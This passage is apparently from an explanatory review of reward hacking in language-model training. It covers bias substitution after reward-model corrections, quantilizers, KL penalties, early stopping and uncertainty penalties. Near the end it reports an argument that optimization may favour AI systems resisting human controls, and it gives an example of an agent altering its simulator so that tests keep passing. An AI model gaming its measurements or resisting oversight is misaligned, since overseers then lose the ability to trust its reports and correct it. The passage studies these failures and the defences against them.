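| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

In the third row, longer answers were less confident and more accurate, so the old reward for length had been holding confidence down and accuracy up. Removing it fixed the bias the developers were looking at, but the language model now gives more confident, less accurate answers, even though the reward for confidence has not changed.

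### Can a better audit tell these outcomes apart?

Suppose the developers audit the reward model on a fixed set of answers from some other source. The old scores, new scores, features and true quality of those answers are the same in all four rows, so any calculation from them gives the same result. This is the idea behind Theorem 3.9 of Lamparth and colleagues, which states that no score computed on the audit distribution can distinguish a removed bias from a relocated one or an overcorrection, even if the auditors know the true reward. Adding more answers of the same kind or using a more sophisticated score does not help.

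The theorem shows that four such language models exist, not that audits usually mislead. It also assumes that the audit answers don't come from the language model the developers will train. If they came from that model before training, the audit would contain the correlations in the table, and the developers could estimate what training would produce by weighting each answer by e^(score/β).

That works only for mild optimization. The number of answers needed for each prompt grows roughly as e^d, where d is the KL divergence in nats, so it is about 12 at 2.5 nats and about 22,000 at 10 nats. A smaller sample will probably contain too few of the answers that the optimizer would favour.

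Audits that only check rankings also miss changes in the scale of the scores. Doubling every score leaves the rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as halving β. Correcting a bias usually changes the scale and therefore the optimization pressure. In the third row of the table, removing length reduces the KL divergence from 1.3 to 1.0 nats although β stays at 1. A corrected reward model can therefore look safer partly because it moves the language model less. Best-of-n sampling avoids this problem because it uses only the ranking, so Crome's results are easier to interpret than comparisons with PPO at the same β.

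According to a second theorem, developers can identify the outcome if they measure the average true reward and the averages of all the relevant features on the answers produced by training with the old score and with the new one. This is close to true by definition, since Lamparth and colleagues define the outcomes by how those averages change. The measurements are hard to get because someone has to judge the true quality of the optimized answers and know which features to watch.

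### A length penalty that made answers worse

To test whether bias substitution happens in practice, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter language model, with GRPO, another reinforcement-learning algorithm. They penalized length by subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from the reward model's score, and repeated each run four times.

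| Measurement | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. A developer who checked only length and that test would have concluded that the penalty worked. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the changes in both.

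Lamparth and colleagues classify this as harmful bias substitution because confidence rose and accuracy fell. They suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models tend to give higher scores to the more confident answers that result. That is plausible, but accuracy changed far more than confidence did. Shorter answers may also have given the model less room to recall or work out the facts, which would have lowered accuracy even if nothing had rewarded confidence. Training with the length penalty but no reward model would help separate these explanations.

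Flattery did not change significantly, although a penalty on length could have encouraged it. In a separate study of 14,375 answers from eight language models, replies to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong were about 125 characters shorter when they took the person's side. Such a correlation between two features makes substitution possible, but apparently not certain.

### Testing published corrections

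A length penalty is crude, so the researchers also tested two published corrections, one by Zeyu Huang and colleagues and one by Daniel Fein and colleagues. They tested both on five reward models under best-of-n sampling. Huang's correction estimates how scores vary with length across all the answers and subtracts that trend. On one set of prompts, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037.

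But best-of-n sampling compares answers to the same prompt. Some questions call for long answers and also tend to get high scores, so length and score are correlated across prompts even if length doesn't affect the score within each one. A correction that subtracts this trend can then make the reward model score short answers higher on every question. After the correction, four of the five reward models had a negative correlation between length and score within prompts, and in three of them it was stronger than the original correlation. On school maths problems, all five had a positive correlation after the correction.

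The effects on quality were mixed. On the first set of prompts, the win rate fell below its starting level in two cases and rose in two others. Accuracy on the maths problems fell by 3.6 points in one case. Fein's correction still improved results for four of the five reward models. Quality can therefore decline even when the audit result is nearly perfect, though these tests give no reason to think that corrections usually do harm.

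Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training. None reported enough evidence to establish that the correction had removed a bias without moving it or overcorrecting:

- In five, true quality fell in at least one setting. For two of these, Huang's and Fein's, the evidence comes from the new tests.
- Twelve others measured an improvement after optimization but did not track enough other features to rule out substitution.
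- The remaining 13 did not measure true quality after optimization.

None of the 30 measured confidence after optimization, although a length penalty is especially likely to affect it. Some of the corrections may well have succeeded, since this shows only that evidence is missing. The standard is also demanding because it requires a full list of the features that should stay the same. A developer who only wants better answers may reasonably accept a contaminated success.

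### Does invariance training still help?

There is evidence that invariance training improves results at moderate pressure. Wang and colleagues found much less flattery after reinforcement learning, and Srivastava and colleagues found better answers when selecting the best of up to 32. Both studies measured optimized answers, as the second theorem requires. The first theorem concerns what an audit can reveal, so it gives no reason to discard a correction that has improved those answers.

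But most of these tests measured only overall quality and the bias that the researchers were trying to remove. Tests of other features are just as important. Srivastava and colleagues found that best-of-n selection with Crome made a language model less likely to comply with harmful requests. It refused harmless requests about as often as with the other methods, so it had not become safer simply by refusing more requests of all kinds. The discrimination test was less reassuring, since the effect of gender rose while that of age fell. Without confidence intervals, we can't tell whether one bias replaced another or the changes were due to chance.

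The more important gap is whether invariance helps under strong optimization. As optimization continues, the true quality of answers can rise and then fall. An invariant reward model might raise that peak, delay it, or do neither, and a lead at a KL divergence of 2.5 nats is compatible with any of these results. To distinguish them, researchers would have to train language models against an invariant and an ordinary reward model, continue well past the point where quality starts to fall in both cases, and compare the models at the same KL divergence.

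### What a test after optimization can certify

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction on at least two different starting models, under best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. They also recommend reporting changes in length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness. They say a good result can certify at most "no substitution within the measured panel", where the panel is the list of features the developers tracked. Correcting several biases at once does not remove this limit, because optimization can still push on an unmeasured feature.

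Their classification also uses averages, which can hide rare failures. If 1,000 optimized answers contain no serious failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent (at 95 percent confidence). At that rate, a system that answers a million questions a day would produce about 3,000 serious failures.

A test result at one level of optimization pressure also may not hold at another. In the bell-curve example, every change is proportional to 1/β, so a measurement at β = 1 also gives the answer at β = 0.1. This only works if the score is a simple weighted sum, which no real reward model guarantees. In Gans's example with three possible answers, a test after moderate optimization would succeed but would not reveal the decline that stronger optimization causes.

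Developers can avoid this extrapolation by testing the model they will release, at the optimization pressure they have applied. The result no longer applies if they train the model further against the same reward model or later use that reward model to choose among many sampled answers, because both add optimization that the test did not include.

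## Which AI objectives respect the limits of what was tested?

With a better reward model, an optimizer can still pursue the highest score outside the tested range. Several designs restrict the optimizer instead. These systems must represent the tested range, for example as the situations a designer had in mind or the answers a model usually gives, and they need a rule for how to act near its edge.

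### A stated reward as evidence

An engineer who writes a reward function usually has particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the stated reward as evidence about what she wants in those situations only, and infers from it which rewards she might have meant.

In their example, an engineer, Alice, builds a robot that should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She is thinking of maps with grass and dirt, so her reward covers only those terrains. Later the robot encounters lava, which her reward does not penalize. If it follows the reward literally, it may take the shortest route, straight through the lava.

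Inverse reward design starts from a set of candidate rewards that Alice might have meant. It assumes that she picked her stated reward because it leads to good behaviour on the training maps:

probability of stating this reward, given a candidate ∝ e^(β × V)

V is the average reward that the candidate assigns to the behaviour the stated reward produces in training. A larger β means Alice is better at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives each candidate a probability. Candidates in which Alice likes grass become less likely, because her stated reward kept the robot off it. But the training maps contain no lava, so candidates that differ only in the value of lava fit her choice equally well. Their relative probabilities don't change, like those of the straight and bent fertilizer laws after a trial that stops at 4 units.

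Suppose each step carries a penalty of 0.1 and three values for a lava cell are equally likely. One route takes 5 steps and crosses a single lava cell, and the other takes 9 steps and avoids it.

| Value of a lava cell | Route through the lava | Route around it |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −10.5 | −0.9 |
| 0 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| +10 | 9.5 | −0.9 |
| Average | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| Worst case | −10.5 | −0.9 |

A robot that is uncertain about the reward still drives through the lava if it maximizes the average reward across the candidate reward functions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the plan with the highest worst-case reward across the candidates. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a later extension, describes the aim as finding actions whose reward varies little between the candidates.

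Worst-case planning needs a reference point because the zero of a reward function is usually arbitrary, and moving it can change which plan looks safest. In the 2017 experiments, the best reference point was the average behaviour that the stated reward produced in training.

The experiments used small simulated maps on which 5 percent of the cells were lava. In the simplest version, the robot had a separate indicator for lava and reliably avoided those cells. It still did well with only 50 raw measurements of each cell and no information that lava existed. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into grass, dirt or target. The classifier had no category for lava and sometimes labelled it as target, which removed the evidence that the terrain was new.

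The last row of the table also shows the method's main drawback, which is that the robot would avoid the new terrain even if it were a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer further questions will be key to solving this. The method also works only if one of its candidate rewards is close to the true one. If the robot recorded terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of those three numbers would match what Alice wants.

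### Noticing when a concept stops applying

Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, has proposed that AI systems should detect when the concepts in their objectives no longer have a clear meaning and then extend those concepts as people would want. He calls this concept extrapolation.

For the software agent that maintains an electricity grid, "few outages" can mean few recorded shutdowns or few customers without power. The two measures rank ordinary years almost identically. They would diverge if the agent loosened the safety thresholds, because recorded shutdowns would fall while the risk of a large blackout rose. The agent should notice this before acting and ask which measure people care about.

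Developers could try to build such an alarm by training several models that fit the labelled data equally well but whose predictions differ as much as possible on new cases. With the coloured digits, one model might learn to classify by shape and another by colour. Their predictions would then differ on a digit in the unexpected colour, and a person could label a few such digits to show which model is right.

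Comparing models gives no warning if they all make the same mistake. Two models of crop growth that both leave out root damage would agree on 20 units of fertilizer. Concept extrapolation is therefore more a research aim than a finished method, and it does not limit the harm from a concept that fails unnoticed.

### Choosing at random from the best 1 percent

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer, a design that does not require anyone to identify which actions are dangerous. MIRI's 2015 announcement illustrates the problem with a program that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the strategies human traders would use. It ranks the actions by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to how common each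 is in the trusted distribution.

This limits the expected harm. Write P(a) for the probability of action a in the trusted distribution and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. An action in the best fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and all others get probability zero. (If an action straddles the cutoff, only part of its probability counts.) So Q(a) is never more than P(a)/q. If each action has a hidden cost c(a) that is never negative, then

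expected cost = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (P(a)/q) c(a) = (1/q) × Σ P(a) c(a)

The last sum is the expected cost under the trusted distribution, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has an expected cost at most 100 times as large.

Suppose one human strategy in a million causes a crash that costs 100 billion dollars. The expected cost of a human strategy is then 100,000 dollars. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes a crash at most once in 10,000 choices, at an expected cost of at most 10 million dollars. If the strategy that causes the crash happened to be the most profitable one, a program that maximized profit would choose it every time.

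Taylor's design gives up some of the proxy score in return. The table assumes that proxy scores in the trusted distribution follow a bell curve.

| Fraction q | Expected cost, at most | Average proxy score, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 times the trusted cost | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 100 times | 2.7 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 times | 4.0 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 times | 4.9 |

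Going from the best 1 percent to the best one in a million less than doubles the score but makes the limit on harm 10,000 times higher. This favours a fairly large q, unless useful actions are extremely rare.

Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee. An answer can be chosen only if it is in the sample, and the chance of that is at most n times its probability in a single draw. The expected harm from the best of 100 answers is therefore at most 100 times that from a single draw, the same limit as for q = 0.01.

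A quantilizer can satisfy the bound and still give worse answers, on average, than the model gives without selection. In Gans's example with three answers, the overrated answer made up 2 percent of the model's output and had the highest score. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would always choose that answer, whose true acceptability is 0.4. With q = 0.5, the average acceptability would be 0.88, compared with 0.74 before selection.

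The bound also requires that costs are never negative. If half the trusted actions did 1,000 dollars of hidden damage and the other half brought 1,000 dollars of hidden benefit, the average cost would be zero, and so would the bound of 100 times that average. But if the proxy favoured the damaging half, the quantilizer would cost 1,000 dollars per action.

The bound also weakens when a system quantilizes each step of a plan separately. If it takes ten steps, each with q = 0.01, some plans could become 100¹⁰ times as likely as in the trusted distribution. Developers would have to apply q to whole plans to keep the factor at 100.

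### When a KL penalty stops protecting

Developers who train chatbots often subtract a penalty from the score:

average score − β × KL divergence from the starting model

Developers who keep a model close to its starting point hope that the reward model will score its answers accurately. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can fail completely if the reward model's errors have a heavy tail. Some models then have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model, but their answers are no better than the starting model's.

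Such a model almost always behaves normally but very occasionally gives an answer with an enormous score. If errors again follow a power law, with a 1/x³ chance of exceeding any x above 1, training could make errors above some threshold more common while leaving everything else nearly unchanged.

| Threshold | Errors above it before training | Errors above it after training | Rise in average score | KL divergence, in nats |
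|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | about 15 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | about 15 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | about 15 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | about 15 | 0.0003 |

The average score rises by the same amount in every row, but the KL divergence falls towards zero because the model changes its answers less and less often. With normal errors of the same spread, raising the average by 15 would require a divergence of at least 150 nats. A quantilizer would also stop the model from raising its average this much through rare, huge errors. With q = 0.01, at most one answer in 10 million could have an error above 1,000.

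KL penalties do better if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Training multiplies an answer's probability by e^(score/β), which equals e^(quality/β) × e^(error/β) because the score is quality plus error. Since the errors are independent of quality, the second factor has the same average at every quality level, so training selects for quality as it would without errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that average quality can rise without limit as the penalty weakens, if quality itself has no upper limit.

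A test for heavy tails in two open reward models found that scores for 16,000 answers from an ordinary chatbot roughly followed a bell curve. Scores for random strings were harder to interpret. The best string found in a separate search for very high scores was so improbable that using it 1 percent of the time would have added 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by about 0.02 points. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings, so others may score much higher.

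If reward models have light tails, it is puzzling that Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw quality fall under optimization. Kwa and colleagues think the explanation is that errors depend on quality. In one of their examples, errors average zero at every level of quality, but only answers of middling quality, between −1 and 1, have any errors at all. The very highest scores then come from middling answers with large errors, so the average quality of the selected answers never rises far. (They give its limit as 0. It is actually 1, because the better of the middling answers need slightly smaller errors, but their point stands.)

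Kwa and colleagues' heavy-tail theorem also does not prove that training would find the harmful models. They think score and divergence are more likely to both grow if developers keep the penalty's strength fixed, and this might still improve quality. They worry more about a fixed cap on divergence, a common practice, because extreme scores then bring a larger gain than better answers do.

Capping the score is one remedy, but it can distort the goal. If a trading program's rewards and losses were capped, ruin would count no more than any other loss at the cap. Another remedy is to change the measure of distance. In 2025 Audrey Huang and colleagues published a version of best-of-n sampling based on chi-squared distance, which averages the ratio of new to old probabilities instead of its logarithm. In the table above, this distance would grow from about 10,000 to about 100 million as the extreme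 answers became rarer. If the errors have a finite variance, limiting the distance also limits how far their average can rise. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) reports that Huang's method kept quality from falling as the number of samples grew, but rarely beat ordinary best-of-n sampling with a well-chosen n.

### Knowing when to stop

Stopping optimization early is a simpler restriction, and it comes with a guarantee if developers know roughly how wrong the proxy is. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) studied small simulated worlds such as grids. A policy's average reward in such a world is the sum of the rewards for each action in each situation, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. Any reward function can therefore be drawn as an arrow in the space of these frequencies, and the proxy's error is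 the angle between its arrow and the goal's.

Training at first moves the policy in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. Some frequencies then reach their limits (a robot can't spend more than 100% of its time at the target), so training has to change direction, and the proxy rises more slowly. After enough of these changes, the policy may be moving away from the goal.

Suppose training now moves at an angle φ to the proxy's arrow, so the proxy rises at cos φ times its fastest possible rate. If the goal's arrow is at most θ away from the proxy's, it is at most φ + θ away from the direction of movement. The goal therefore still rises as long as φ + θ is less than 90 degrees, which is the same condition as

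cos φ > sin θ

Developers should therefore stop when the proxy's rate of increase per unit of change in the frequencies falls below sin θ times its fastest rate. This threshold is 17 percent of the fastest rate when θ is 10 degrees, 50 percent when θ is 30 degrees, and 87 percent when θ is 60 degrees.

Without such a rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. The rule prevented the fall every time, but it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of world. It lost this reward because it stops as soon as any goal within the permitted angle might start to fall, even if the actual goal would have kept rising.

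If the true angle is larger than θ, the guarantee fails, and the result can be as bad as with no rule at all. The angle also depends on situations that nobody has tested. Suppose Alice's proxy gives 1 for the target and 0 for lava, but the goal gives 1 and −10. On those two coordinates, the arrows are 84 degrees apart, even though the proxy and the goal agree completely on maps without lava. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of the true reward, but this works only if the experts also judge cases like the lava.

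Marklund and colleagues treat early stopping and staying close to a starting policy as ways of limiting an AI system's capabilities. They prove that a system under weaker optimization can beat the best uninformed policy, however little information about the goal developers can put into its proxy, and they call this result Goldilocks' Law. The theorem requires that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value.

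We can see why by looking at very light pressure. If λ measures the pressure, the average true value at first changes by about

λ × covariance between proxy value and true value among the starting policies

Any proxy that tends to be higher for the better starting policies therefore gives some improvement, but the improvement may be tiny, and the theorem does not give the right value of λ. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that limiting capabilities also limits what an AI system can achieve. For example, a system held close to existing treatments is unlikely to find a new kind of cure.

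### Marking down unfamiliar answers

A system can lower the score of each answer that looks unfamiliar, instead of restricting the whole distribution of answers. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this pessimism because it treats an uncertain score as too high.

Yu and colleagues built a version called caution. They trained a small network to predict what a reward model's internal features would be for typical answers. The prediction should be accurate for answers like those in its training data and poor for strange ones. At selection time, the score becomes

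reward model's score − λ × prediction error

and the answer with the highest result wins. Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. They generated up to 512 answers per question with a 3-billion-parameter model. The predictor's training data consisted only of answers to school maths problems (GSM8K). Each cell shows the highest percentage of correct answers at any sample size, followed by the percentage at 512.

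| Test | Reward model alone | Caution penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 79.3, 71.5 | 81.3, 80.3 | 82.6, 81.1 |
| Harder maths (MATH-500) | 11.5, 8.5 | 13.6, 11.9 | 12.3, 10.1 |
| Mixed reasoning (BigBench-Hard) | 17.3, 1.7 | 22.9, 22.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |

Adding the penalty helped on all three tests. On school maths, the extra caution raised peak accuracy by 3.3 points and accuracy at 512 answers by 9.6 points. By 512 answers, the ordinary method was already past the sample size where it was most accurate.

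On the harder tests, the penalty worked better alone than combined with the reward model. In those cases it acted more as a replacement for the reward model's score, favouring typical answers, than as a correction to it. Part of the penalty's benefit may come from format. In one example, the answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was long, wrong and missing the required final line. The penalty moved it to 996th place.

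A more accurate predictor can be worse at detecting strange answers. The larger networks had about half the prediction error of the small ones but selected slightly fewer correct answers. Yu and colleagues think the larger networks had also become good at predicting the features of strange answers. They also proved that caution beats ordinary best-of-n sampling in a simplified model with linear rewards, under fairly strong conditions. The experiments stop at a KL divergence of about 5.2 nats and test only selection, not training.

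### Measuring the goal after every step

Developers can also extend the tested range gradually. They optimize a little, measure the goal on the system's new answers, and continue only if the result has improved. If the result is worse, they go back one step.

Designers can also use the measurements to improve the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues suggest starting with a rough reward function and refining it whenever their stopping rule indicates that its ambiguity has begun to matter. Marklund and colleagues recommend updating the proxy as the system works. The designer can comment on what the system does, the system can ask about outcomes it is uncertain of, and it can learn from its surroundings what the designer wants. Their theorem about catastrophe assumes a fixed proxy, so it doesn't apply to such a system, but they leave open when continual updating would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

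The number of rated answers developers need depends on how small a decline they want to catch. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 1, an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall of 0.1 between two steps, at the usual 5 percent significance level, requires about 1,600 rated answers from each step. Halving the size of each step would roughly quadruple that number, because the decline between steps would also be about half as large.

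Stepwise optimization fails if the goal collapses between two steps, as when the number in Ariane 5's software exceeded its limit. A bound on the slope would give a safe step size, just as a similar bound gave a maximum dose for the fertilizer, but the measurements so far cannot establish that bound.

It also fails when the change can't be reversed. A farmer can use less fertilizer next year, but a company can't withdraw a secret that its AI system has published. Maier and colleagues fear that control over advanced AI systems, once lost, will also be impossible to recover. They argue that optimizing a system for performance favours whatever keeps it running, and that human controls rule out some high-scoring behaviour. Optimization would then favour resisting those controls, perhaps before any measurement showed a problem. If they are right, developers need to set a limit in advance, because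 by the time a test detected the change they might be unable to act on it. The argument is strongest for systems that can act on their own over long periods, and much weaker for choosing among 512 answers to a maths problem.

Finally, someone has to be able to measure the goal. Raters may be unable to tell whether a long proof is correct, and the effects of medical advice may take years to appear. A system may also be able to influence the measurement. If the grid agent alters the simulator, for example, a new test after every step will keep showing success.

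### What the restrictions cost

The designs represent the tested range in different ways, and this largely determines what each can guarantee.

| Design | What represents the tested range | Guarantee, if its assumptions hold | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design | The situations the designer had in mind | The best worst case among the candidate rewards | Avoids good surprises too |
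| Quantilizer | A trusted distribution of actions | Expected harm at most 1/q times the trusted amount | Rarely finds very unusual solutions |
| KL penalty | The starting model | Quality improves if errors are light-tailed and independent of it | Smaller gains from training |
| Early stopping | The largest angle between proxy and goal | The goal does not fall | 10 to 44 percent of the reward in simulations |
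| Caution | Typical answers | Better than best-of-n in a simplified linear model | Marks down unusual but correct answers |
| Stepwise optimization | The last step at which people measured the goal | Finds a gradual decline soon after it starts | Repeated measurement |

The most obvious objection to keeping a system near the tested range is that it loses performance. Caution shows that a restriction can improve results when the unrestricted system has already gone too far, but this cannot be true in general, because some of the most valuable actions lie outside anything people have tried. Asking people about promising but unfamiliar options would recover some of this value, but it would take up their time.

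Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on the harm it prevents. Few people would give up a third of a chatbot's improvement to avoid an occasional rambling answer, but they might well accept the same loss in a system that runs an electricity grid.

A quantilizer also needs a trusted distribution that is known to carry very little risk, because with q = 0.01 it only keeps harm within 100 times the trusted amount. For that bound to keep the risk of disaster below 1 in 10,000, the trusted distribution's risk must be below 1 in a million. Establishing this by observation alone, at 95 percent confidence, takes about 3 million cases without a disaster, and no such record exists for actions that people rarely take.

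A record from one setting may also be misleading in another. For example, doses that farmers chose for clay soil may be harmful on sandy soil. Human actions are often safe partly because the person keeps watching and corrects mistakes, and a system that copies only the first action loses that protection. The starting model in chatbot training is a particularly doubtful baseline because it learned from an enormous range of human writing, including deceptive and dangerous text. Staying close to it therefore does not prove good behaviour.

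### Can an optimizer get around the restrictions?

A detector of unfamiliar answers is learned, so an optimizer can exploit it just as it exploits a reward model. In the caution experiments this danger was small, because the system only chose among answers that an ordinary model had produced. If developers trained a model to maximize the combined score, training would favour answers that the reward model overrates and the detector wrongly scores as familiar. Updating the detector after each round would help only if people found such answers and labelled them.

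A quantilizer with a fixed base distribution is harder to defeat. It picks at random from the top fraction q of actions, as ranked by the proxy, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. For best-of-n sampling, the corresponding limit is n. Both limits follow from the sampling procedure, so they hold however badly the proxy ranks the actions, and neither method needs a detector.

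This protection disappears if developers train a new model to imitate the quantilizer's choices. Maier and colleagues point out that trained systems almost never satisfy their objective exactly. The network may be unable to represent the right behaviour, the training data are finite, and training stops before it finds the best solution. Even a network that matched the quantilizer on every training prompt could therefore respond to a new prompt with an action that is very unlikely under the trusted distribution.
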